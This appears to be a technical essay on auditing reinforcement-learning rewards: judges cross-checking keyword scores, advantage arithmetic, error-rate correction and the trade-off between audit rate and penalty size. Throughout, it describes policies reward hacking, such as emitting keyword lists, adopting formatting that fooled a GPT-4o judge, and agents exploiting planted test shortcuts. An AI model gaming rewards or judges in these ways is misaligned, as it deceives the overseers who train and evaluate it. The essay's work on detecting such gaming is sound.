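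Wang and colleagues combine replacement with a fine proportional to how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the word list would receive 0.2 − 0.3F, where F is now the fine per unit of excess gap. At p = 0.1 with perfect audits, F would have to exceed 4, making the actual fine more than 1.2. Li and colleagues use a penalty that reflects the original reward, a, around a reference value, b, so a caught false accept receives 2b − a.

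### Why discounting a whole batch changes little

A sample of audits also gives evidence about the responses that were not audited. If the judge flags 30% of the audited responses, a developer might trust the keyword score less and multiply every K in the batch by 0.7. This scaling has no effect under the usual form of GRPO when the keyword score is the only reward.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, write the advantage as

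Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 0.7 also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by 0.7. The factor cancels, and the word list's advantage is still about +1.3.

Some training programs subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one such program, for training a judge model, where dividing would have amplified small differences in calibration. Without the division, the discount would shrink the list's advantage in the shop's group from +0.3 to +0.21 and the useful answer's from +0.1 to +0.07. The policy would learn more slowly from this batch, but the update would still push it three times as hard towards the list as towards the useful answer.

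A discount can change which answer scores higher when the reward has another term. Suppose the shop adds 0.1 for any answer that states a time limit as a number. The useful answer mentions "30 days" and scores 0.9, while the list still scores 1.0. If the program multiplies only the keyword part by a factor d, the list scores d and the useful answer scores 0.8d + 0.1. The useful answer scores higher when d is below 0.5.

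Whether discounting keywords helps depends on what the other term rewards. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal terms and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, leaving no room for the answer line at the end. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Discounting citations and legal terms would have given more influence to the length term, which rewarded the long responses that crowded out the answers.

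### Combined rewards for checkable instructions

These break-even points come from arithmetic, and no published training run appears to have tested them. Several designs use parts of the procedure, usually with a second scorer applied to every eligible response.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried the second reward they had suggested for overall quality. A learned reward model scored every response that earned something from the instruction checks. If the score was above 7, which was close to the model's average, the program added 1 to the reward. Otherwise, it subtracted 0.5. Responses that earned nothing from the checks kept their original reward.

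The table compares the results on IFEval, on AlpacaEval 2 and on IFBench, a benchmark with 58 kinds of instruction that were not used in training:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Instruction checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward restored most of the lost chat quality but erased most of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may partly explain this, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and their runs typically took about 2,000. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) criticises such mixtures for trading one ability against the other without fixing the cause. Its method also checks whether the response meets the user's intent and adds trip wires meant to detect reward hacking.

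The sampled check could also use a bonus like the one in this design. If the shop added 1 for a good audit and subtracted 0.5 for a bad one, then with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 the useful answer would earn more than the list once p exceeded about 0.16. With the 0.5 penalty alone, p would have to be above 0.47. However, two equally good answers would often receive very different rewards, depending on which one was audited.

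Yoon and colleagues tested a gentler version with a language-model judge. A response that met at least one instruction earned an extra 0.1 if its judge score was above that judge's average. The main reward was the share of instructions met. Each prompt had one to five instructions, so meeting one more was worth at least 0.2. The bonus could separate responses that met equally many instructions, but it could not outweigh meeting an extra one. In the kettle example, a bonus of 0.1 would bring the useful answer's reward to 0.9, still below the word list's.

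They compared the sampled judge with their own method, which uses a middle range of likelihood instead. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a quality rating of 5.43 and met the instructions on 26.9% of prompts, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for the likelihood method. When the policy's starting model was the judge, quality was only 4.64. The quality ratings may somewhat favour the models trained with a judge, because the training judge and the final evaluator used the same prompt.

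### The agreement gate

In a 2026 Stanford course report, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar studied the rule that both scorers must accept a response. Countdown is an arithmetic game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers created an unreliable check by flipping the program's verdicts at random.

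Let v be the probability that the unreliable check accepts a wrong answer, and q the probability that the judge does. If their errors are independent, a wrong answer passes both with probability vq. With v and q both at 10%, the gate cuts the false-accept rate from 10% to 1%. If the errors are correlated, the rate becomes

cv + (1 − c)vq,

where c runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. At c = 0.5, the gate leaves 5.5%.

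The researchers then ran a real judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over 1,600 recorded responses. It wrongly accepted about 25% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 6% of correct ones. They calculated how much of the training signal would go to false accepts under MaxRL, a method that gives extra weight to rare successes. On one set of responses, with 10% of the check's verdicts flipped, the gate cut that share from 30.8% to 12.4%. A simulated judge with a 10% error rate cut it to 4.0%.

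Budianu and Bejar tested the gate in a small simulation with 48 prompts and 12 possible actions, without training a language model. The gate raised accuracy from 0.455 to 0.591 when 10% of verdicts were wrong, but lowered it slightly, from 0.665 to 0.641, when all verdicts were correct. Random errors are also an easier problem than keyword gaming, because a policy can't learn to repeat a random error, but it can learn to produce a word list that earns full marks every time.

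The gate stops far fewer false accepts when the judge reads only a sample of answers. With the real judge's error rate, a full gate would lower a 10% false-accept rate to about 2.5%. At an audit rate of 10%, the false-accept rate would still be about 9.25%, because the judge would never see most of the wrong answers.

### Checking human essay scores

ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, has long compared two imperfect scorers. Its e-rater program scores essays using features such as grammar, mechanics, organisation and how closely an essay's vocabulary matches that of good and bad essays on the same topic. The last feature resembles the shop's word list but is more elaborate.

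*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that uses e-rater's automatic score only to decide whether an essay needs more human reading. A person scores the essay first. If that score is close to e-rater's, it stands. If the two differ too much, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. If the human scores differ by more than one point, another person reads the essay.

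Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005), in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, report a test with 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. The score from one occasion, based on at least four human ratings, served as the standard for judging different ways of scoring the other:

| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point of the standard |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 72.9% |
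| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person and e-rater combined | 77.7% |

The check led to a second human reading about 15% of the time and achieved about 70% of the improvement expected from giving every essay a second reader. Rereading a random 15% of essays would have raised agreement to only about 73.5%. The check did better because e-rater scored every essay, so the extra readings went to the doubtful ones. The shop can't copy this directly because the comparison comes from its expensive scorer.

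When the sampled judge disagrees with the keyword-based reward, the system could send the response to a stronger judge or a person before changing the reward. Essay scoring uses extra readings after a disagreement in a similar way, which protects the score from an unreliable checker. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014), ETS researchers deliberately biased the e-rater model. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed slightly better with all-human scoring than before. Without a second review, a similar bias in the judge would directly affect the rewards.

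Essay scoring also shows why the direction of a gap is informative. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) mentions an experiment in which people tried to fool an early version of e-rater. One essay repeated several paragraphs 37 times, and e-rater gave it the highest possible score while human readers gave it the lowest. ETS later fixed that weakness, but *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that e-rater scores AI-generated essays higher than human readers do, because polished language no longer implies good reasoning.

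## What does a disagreement mean, and how many audits does it take to measure one?

Several problems can produce a large gap, so a flagged answer isn't necessarily bad. But the average gap over many audits can show how much the keyword score overstates quality, at least by the judge's standard.

### Four explanations for a large gap

Suppose an answer has K = 1.0 and J = 0.2. It may be a false accept, like the bare word list, or the judge may have made a mistake, such as missing the correct deadline in a very short answer.

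The two scores can also differ because the scorers define the task differently. If a customer asks for a refund after 45 days, the right answer may use all five keywords to explain that it is too late. A judge instructed to rate helpfulness could give this answer a low score because the customer gets no refund.

Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, found a disagreement of this kind when they labelled 4.2 million training examples by whether the response delivers what the request asked for. They took a sample of responses that the first judge had marked as failures in all five of its passes and gave them to a second judge with the same instructions. The second judge agreed on only 19.5% of them. Most of the disputed responses said that the supplied text didn't contain the answer, which the first judge treated as a failure to deliver and the second usually accepted.

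The remaining explanation is noise, meaning the judge would give a different score on another run. Any two of the first judge's passes agreed on about 98% of examples, but 52% to 60% of the examples it flagged in one pass were not flagged in all five. Overall agreement is high because most examples are unproblematic and get the same label every time.

Running the judge again can therefore reveal unstable flags. Glass and Miron found that a single pass matched the human labels on 83.3% of 450 examples. On the 300 examples where all five passes gave the same label, agreement was 92.0%. The extra passes identified difficult examples to set aside, but didn't correct any labels. They can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

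Disagreement also tends to concentrate where the standard is vague. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but didn't help on new data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

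One of the three tasks had no pattern to learn, so a score above 50% could only come from luck or from fitting the test labels. The judges differed on how far above 50% a score had to be to look suspicious, and one flagged 11.7% of runs while the other flagged 21.0%. This task accounted for 57 of their 81 disagreements. They still agreed on 86.4% of its runs, but kappa fell to 0.52, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both judges flag few runs.

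Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with 31 human labels. They chose mostly difficult runs, especially those where the judges disagreed. After they excluded unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 runs. Where the judges agreed with each other, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 runs. These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, but they include five runs where both judges disagreed with the human label.

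### When phrase matching and a judge disagree about refusals

Research on refusals offers some of the best evidence on whether a keyword score or a judge is more often right. Many researchers detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and several have compared this method with a judge and human labels.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, includes an early comparison that favours the judge. Its language models are now old, but more recent comparisons also favour the judge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested phrase matching and WildGuard, a language model trained to classify refusals and harmful content, on responses where the human annotators agreed. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 human-labelled responses to compare phrase matching with a judge fine-tuned for the task.

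| Comparison | Measure | Phrase matching | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SORRY-Bench* | Kappa with people | 0.37 | 0.79 (GPT-4o) |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Kappa with people | 0.80 | 0.93 (WildGuard) |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Kappa with people | 0.54 | 0.80 (fine-tuned) |
| Glass and Miron | Share of human-labelled failures found | 4.1% | 94.1% (WildGuard) |

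Phrase matching often misses more refusals than it falsely reports. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 93.0% of the responses that phrase matching labeled as refusals were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample. In one set-up in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for stock opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of responses to unsafe prompts, while WildGuard found them in 97.5% of the same responses. A model could therefore appear to refuse less just by dropping those openings.

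The list that Glass and Miron tested also made the opposite error. Their judge had marked 81% of the responses the list matched as compliant in all five passes. The list matched them because ordinary answers also contain phrases such as "I cannot". The list's score was very low partly because it was built to find only refusals, while their label also covers responses that fail to deliver for other reasons.

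A judge isn't automatically better than a word list. In *SORRY-Bench*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with ordinary instructions had a kappa of 0.39, about the same as phrase matching. Fine-tuning the model on human labels raised its kappa to 0.81. These comparisons don't include errors caused by gaming, since the phrase lists were not used as training rewards.

### Why most flags can be wrong

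A judge can be right about most answers and still be wrong about most of those it flags. This happens when false accepts are rare, because the good answers that the judge could flag by mistake then far outnumber the false accepts it could catch.

Suppose the shop audits 1,000 responses with a judge that flags 90% of false accepts (r = 0.9) and 5% of good answers (f = 0.05):

| | 10% false accepts | 2% false accepts |
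| --- | --- | --- |
| False accepts | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| Good answers | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong flags | 45 | 49 |
| All flags | 135 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 27% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. The number of wrong flags hardly changes, but the number of correct ones falls by four-fifths.

These error rates are realistic for a good judge on a clear task. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), the best of seven refusal detectors found 95.9% of refusals in 2,250 human-labelled responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. On the much larger set from Glass and Miron, where 1.28% of responses were unanimous failures, WildGuard found 96.8% of those failures, but 19.5% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-flag rate of about 5%. The share of correct flags may be higher, because the comparison used labels from another judge,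 which missed some failures.

The penalty can still work when most flags are wrong. A false accept is still 18 times as likely as a good answer to be flagged, and whether the useful answer earns more than the bare list depends on r and f, not on how common the list is. But with 2% false accepts, most penalties fall on good answers, so someone who reads only the flagged responses will mostly see the judge's mistakes.

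### Recovering the true rate from the flag rate

The share of audited responses that the judge flags is a biased estimate of the share that are false accepts. In the example it was 13.5% when the true share was 10%, and 6.7% when the true share was 2%. If the shop knows r and f, it can correct this. Let h be the true share of false accepts among the audited responses. Then

flag rate = r × h + f × (1 − h).

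The two terms are the correct and the wrong flags. Solving for h gives

h = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

With a flag rate of 13.5%, h = (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%. With a flag rate of 6.7%, h is 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for judges and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that r is larger than f. If a small sample has a flag rate below f, the formula gives a negative number, which is usually reported as zero.

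To estimate r and f, the shop needs people to label some responses that the judge has also scored, so that it can count how often the judge flags the false accepts and the good answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which corresponds to r = 0.87 and f = 0.03. The researchers then used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

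The human labels are usually the main source of uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for both samples. In its simplest form, the variance of the estimate is

[φ(1 − φ)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where φ is the flag rate among n audits, and people have labelled m₀ good answers and m₁ false accepts. With 1,000 audits, 100 labels of each kind and the rates in the 10% example, the estimate is 10% plus or minus about 5 points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about f. If people instead label 160 good answers and 40 false accepts, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 points without any extra work. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten labels of each kind, to choose the split.

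With 2% false accepts and 100 labels of each kind, the margin is still about 5 points, so the shop couldn't tell whether it had any false accepts. More audits alone wouldn't solve this, because the shop would still be unsure whether the judge's false-flag rate was 5% or 7%.

Estimating r is also difficult because the shop must find false accepts that the judge missed. In the 10% example, the 865 unflagged responses contain only ten of them, so a person reading 65 at random would find fewer than one on average. Glass and Miron had this problem when people found only four failures among 150 responses that the judge had passed unanimously. Scaled up to the whole collection, those four would imply that the responses the judge unanimously failed include only about 30% of all failures, but the researchers considered four too few to support a conclusion. The shop could write its own false accepts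 to test the judge, although they might be easier to recognise than those a policy produces in training.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, provided r and f stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether those rates carry over from one model's answers to another's. He measured Youden's index, r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had an index of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Because the correction divides by this index, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the flag rate by about 11. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

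The policy also changes during training, so error rates from an early checkpoint may not apply later. Suppose the policy replaces bare lists with fluent false statements, and the catch rate drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If 10% of responses are still false accepts, the flag rate falls from 13.5% to 10.5%. With the old error rates, the formula would put the false-accept share at 6.5%, and the shop would think false accepts were becoming less common. The shop therefore needs new human labels from time to time.

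The labelled sample should include several answers to the same prompt, since GRPO compares answers within a group. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Using the judge to pick one of the four answers gave only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. A judge can therefore estimate the average quality of a batch adequately but still be poor at deciding which answer in a group deserves a penalty.

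### Using the average gap as a measurement

The shop doesn't need a flag threshold to measure how inflated its keyword scores are. It can use the difference estimator, a standard method from survey statistics:

estimated average judge score = average K over all responses − average gap in the audited sample.

Suppose 10,000 responses have an average keyword score of 0.82. The shop audits 500 at random and finds an average gap of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate is 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.3 / √500, or about 0.026. So the judge would probably have given the 10,000 responses an average score between 0.64 and 0.70.

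The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of audits. About 140 audits would give a margin of 0.05, and about 3,500 would give 0.01. The margin depends on the number of audits, not the audit rate, so 500 audits would be almost as informative for a million responses as for 10,000. Comparing two checkpoints is harder. With 500 audits of each, the margin for the change in the average gap is about 0.037, so an increase from 0.15 to 0.18 could easily be due to chance.

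These margins are valid only if the audited responses are independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to share faults, which makes the real margin wider. A common remedy is to calculate the margin by resampling whole groups of related responses. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers, each with all the comments on it.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the difference estimator to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method combines an easily computed prediction for every case with a small number of trusted labels. The prediction can be badly biased, because the method estimates the bias from the labelled sample and subtracts it. Here the keyword score is the prediction and the judge supplies the labels.

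The keyword score makes the estimate more precise only if it tracks the judge's score. If J had a standard deviation of 0.4, a plain average of 500 judge scores would have a margin of 0.035, and the shop would need about 890 audits to match the difference estimator's 0.026. But if the policy learns to get K = 1.0 on every response, the gap becomes 1 − J, which varies exactly as much as J does, so the keyword score no longer makes the estimate more precise.

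If the two scores move in opposite directions, the difference estimator is worse than a plain average of the judge's scores. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, chosen from the data. For an average, the formula becomes

average J in the sample + λ × (average K over all responses − average K in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 the keyword score drops out. The shop can therefore use the keyword score when it helps and give it little weight after the policy has gamed it.

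### When some responses are more likely to be audited

The simple average gap is unbiased only if every response has the same chance of being audited. The shop might prefer to audit high-scoring answers more often, since any false accepts would be among them. It would then need to weight each audited response by the inverse of its probability of being audited.

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 responses have high keyword scores and an average gap of 0.22, while the other 4,000 have an average gap of 0.045. The true average gap across all responses is 0.15. The shop audits 20% of the first group (1,200 responses) and 5% of the second (200). A plain average of those 1,400 gaps would be about 0.195, because high-scoring responses are overrepresented. Correct weighting counts each audit in the first group as 5 responses and each in the second as 20, which gives an estimate of 0.15.

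Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that the unweighted average can stay wrong no matter how many audits there are. In their setting, a language-model judge scores the cases and people do the audits. The probability of auditing a case may depend on the judge's score and on earlier results, but not on what the audit will find. The program must record this probability for each case, since the weights depend on it.

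Every kind of response needs some chance of being audited, because no weight can make up for cases that nobody checks. Very small probabilities also cause trouble. If the shop audits some responses only 1% of the time, each of those audits has a weight of 100, so a few unusual cases can dominate the estimate. Ao and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability. Above that minimum, the estimate is most precise when the probability is proportional to the typical size of the gap (strictly, the square root of its expected square).

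The PP-LUCB algorithm uses these estimates to choose between several versions of a service. It evaluates the current leader and its closest rival, directs audits to the cases where the judge seems least reliable, and stops when the leader's confidence interval lies entirely above the others. Its intervals remain valid when someone checks the results repeatedly, unlike ordinary 95% intervals. If the shop checked an ordinary interval after every batch and stopped at the first alarming result, it would raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time.

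In a test on customer-support tickets, PP-LUCB chose the best model in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. In simulations, targeted audits cut total cost by 48% to 50% compared with uniform audits. These savings apply to comparisons between fixed systems. During training, the policy keeps changing, so older audits gradually become less relevant.

### Corrected to the judge's standard

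The difference estimator removes the keyword score's bias relative to the judge, but it can't remove the judge's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the small sample has gold-standard labels. If the shop uses a judge instead, 0.67 is an estimate of the average score the judge would have given all 10,000 responses. If the judge is too generous by 0.1 on average, the true figure is 0.57, and more audits would reduce the sampling error without correcting that bias.

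People can correct the judge the same way the judge corrects the keyword score. Suppose the shop has both people and the judge score a separate random sample of 100 responses. The judge's scores are 0.06 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.67 − 0.06 = 0.61. Its margin grows from 0.026 to about 0.056 because the human sample is small, but the estimate is now of the average score people would give.

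In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes a case where a judge's scores were much further from the truth than those of a simple string match. Su trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer questions, using rewards from GPT-4o, a judge that had the correct answer to each question. After about 400 training steps, the share of answers the judge accepted on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to a peak of about 95%.

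At the end of training, Su checked a fixed sample of 150 of those questions by searching each response for the reference answer or its main words. The judge accepted 31.3% of the responses in the sample, but only 6.7% of the sample contained the reference answer. Of the accepted responses, 85% lacked it.

Noise couldn't explain the result. When Su ran the judge five times on the same responses, it accepted 32% to 34% each time and gave 95% to 97% of the responses the same grade in all five runs. The policy had instead learned a style with headings, bullet points and "Key context" sections. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to other models' answers while keeping their content, the judge accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them in most comparisons.

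If Su had treated the string match as the keyword score and the judge as the standard, the difference estimator would have wrongly raised 6.7% to 31.3%. The string match was more reliable here because each question had a short factual answer that a correct response would normally include. The record should also keep negative gaps, because a cross-check that looked only for K well above J would have missed every wrong answer that the judge accepted and that lacked the reference.

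### How slowly rare hacks surface

Five hundred audits can measure the average gap well and still reveal little about a rare hack. Suppose 1% of responses are false accepts of a new kind, the audit rate is 10% and the judge catches 90% of those it reads. The chance that any given response is a hack, goes to the judge and receives a flag is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

For a batch of 256 responses, the chance of at least one catch is

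1 − (1 − 0.0009)²⁵⁶ ≈ 21%.

So about four out of five batches contain no catch. It takes 13 batches, or about 3,300 responses, to have a 95% chance of at least one catch. With a false-flag rate of 5%, those 13 batches would produce about three correct flags and 16 wrong ones. The shop could easily overlook the new hack unless someone read the flagged responses and noticed that several shared the same fault.

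Hacks that cluster on particular prompts take even longer to detect. If each batch has 16 prompts with 16 responses each, and the policy hacks every response to 1% of prompts, the overall hack rate is still 1%. But most batches now contain no hacks, and the chance of catching one in a given batch falls from 21% to about 12%, assuming that the judge's errors are independent. When a batch does contain a hacked prompt, the audits have a good chance of catching more than one example.

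Finding no hacks only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If people reread every flag from 500 random audits and find no real hacks, the hack rate could still be as high as about 0.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a training run with a million responses, that could mean almost 7,000 rewarded hacks.

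## How should the audit rate be traded against the size of the penalty?

In the kettle example, the judge flags 90% of the bare word lists it reads and 5% of the useful answers. A subtracted penalty then deters the list once the audit rate times the penalty, p × F, is greater than about 0.235. The shop could audit half of all answers and subtract 0.5, audit 10% and subtract 2.5, or audit 1% and subtract 25. With each choice, the average reward is 0.775 for the list and about 0.788 for the useful answer. The closest training experiment found that frequent, smaller penalties work better, even though auditing less often saves money and raising the penalty costs nothing.

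### The argument for rare, large fines

The case for auditing rarely comes from an essay on crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a later reprint, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If the chance of conviction is p and the fine is F, the expected value of the offence is

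p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is what the offender gains and U measures how much the offender values an outcome. For someone who cares only about the average gain, this reduces to Y − pF. Halving p and doubling F then makes no difference to the offender, but it saves money on police and courts. Society would do best to make p tiny and the fine enormous. The fine itself costs society almost nothing, because someone else receives the money.

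Becker's theory doesn't always favour rare, large fines, because the result depends on the offender's attitude to risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine, and people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the punishment, and he infers that offenders tend to like risk.

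### Why training may respond differently

A policy doesn't weigh up risks in this way. The training program turns rewards into updates, and in the simplest methods the average update depends only on each response's average reward. Over an unlimited number of responses, training would treat the shop's three choices alike. But a real run has a limited number of responses, and rarer audits make the rewards noisier:

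| Audit rate | Penalty | Share of word lists penalized | Standard deviation of a list's reward | Reward of a useful answer flagged by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 9% | 0.72 | −1.7 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.9% | 2.36 | −24.2 |

At an audit rate of 1%, about 110 lists receive full marks for each one that receives a penalty. The policy could learn to write lists long before it has received enough penalties to discourage them.

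Each mistaken flag also does more damage when audits are rarer and penalties are larger. With 1% audits, only one useful answer in 2,000 receives a penalty, but its reward drops to −24.2. The next update pushes the policy hard away from an answer it should have reinforced. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical analysis of agents who adapt to a scoring rule, also finds that deterrence depends on the audit probability times the penalty. It warns that false positives can create an "over-penalization trap".

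If the training program divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, p × F no longer determines the result even on average. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that every advantage in a group of G responses then lies between −√(G − 1) and √(G − 1). For the four kettle answers, the limits are −1.73 and 1.73. A penalty of 2.5 gives the word list an advantage of −1.71, and a penalty of 25 gives it −1.73, so making the penalty ten times larger barely changes the advantage.

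The larger penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between the other answers. With a penalty of 2.5, the useful answer's advantage is 0.43 higher than that of the weakest answer, "A refund can take some days." With a penalty of 25, the difference is 0.04, so training hardly distinguishes between the two answers.

A list that escapes the audit still has an advantage of +1.3. In this group, however large the penalty, training favours the useful answer on average only if the judge catches about a quarter of the lists. With r = 0.9, that requires an audit rate of about 28%, even if the judge never flags a useful answer by mistake.

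### An experiment with a constant expected fine

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's prediction by varying the audit rate while keeping p × F at 1. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 600 steps, with 512 responses per step. A small learned reward model scored every response. An audit replaced that score with a trusted score, which was the average from two larger reward models, and subtracted any fine.

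In pilot runs of 150 steps, expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the difference in average gap between a run with no audits and one that audited everything. An expected fine of 1 was chosen because it was the only value that closed between a quarter and three-quarters of the difference.

The trusted score was used in training, so it could no longer serve as a neutral test. Two Gemma 4 models instead compared the final policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons that the final policy won and the unbacked share, which is the part of the reward model's gain that the trusted score didn't confirm. Results are averages over two or three runs, and the audit counts are calculated from the audit rates.

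| Training | Audits per run | Win rate | Unbacked share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 0 | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.02, F = 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.05, F = 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| p = 0.2, F = 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| p = 0.05, replacement without a fine | 15,400 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Audits triggered by disagreement, F = 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Trusted score for every response | 307,200 | 0.757 | −0.26 |
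| Length penalty | 0 | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two reward models | 0 | 0.614 | 0.22 |

Among the three runs with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Under Becker's prediction, their win rates would have been similar. Most of the rise came between 2% and 5%, but the runs at 5% varied more than the others, so the experiment doesn't show precisely where more frequent audits stop helping.

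Rare, severe audits halved the unbacked share, from 0.41 to 0.20, but barely improved the answers. The 5% audits produced almost the same unbacked share and a clearly higher win rate. A developer who watched only the average gap would have thought the two audit settings worked equally well.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise in the training signal. About one in ten of the starting model's responses had a gap above the tolerance, so at first a 2% audit rate would have produced about ten audits and one very large fine per step. A 20% rate would have produced about 100 audits and ten smaller fines. The most negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at 20% and −28.7 at 2%, where a few fined responses dominated each update.

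Advantages this extreme are possible because the training method, RLOO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that RLOO gives the same advantages as GRPO without that division, apart from a constant factor, so the results apply most directly to that form of GRPO. With the division, no advantage in a group of eight could fall below −2.65, and very large penalties would fail because they would reach that limit.

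More frequent audits also put more trusted scores into the training, which could improve the answers without any deterrence. Wang and colleagues tested this with 5% audits that replaced the score but added no penalty. These raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding the penalty brought the gain to 0.043, so the penalty accounted for most of the benefit at that rate. They didn't repeat the test at 20%, where audits replace four times as many scores, so some of the advantage of frequent audits may come from the trusted scores.

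Two common remedies without audits did worse than no remedy. The length penalty cut the average response from 424 to 152 tokens and lowered the win rate to 0.604. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores lengthened the average response to 728 tokens and lowered the win rate to 0.614. That remedy also halved the unbacked share, which is another reason not to judge a cross-check by the gap alone.

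### Correcting for a low audit rate

Replacing the scores of audited responses also did little in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The experiment trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. The weak reward encouraged copying the suggestion, which was right only about 30% of the time. With the weak reward alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. Final accuracy was 32.0% when 5% of responses received verified scores, and 44.8% when 20% did.

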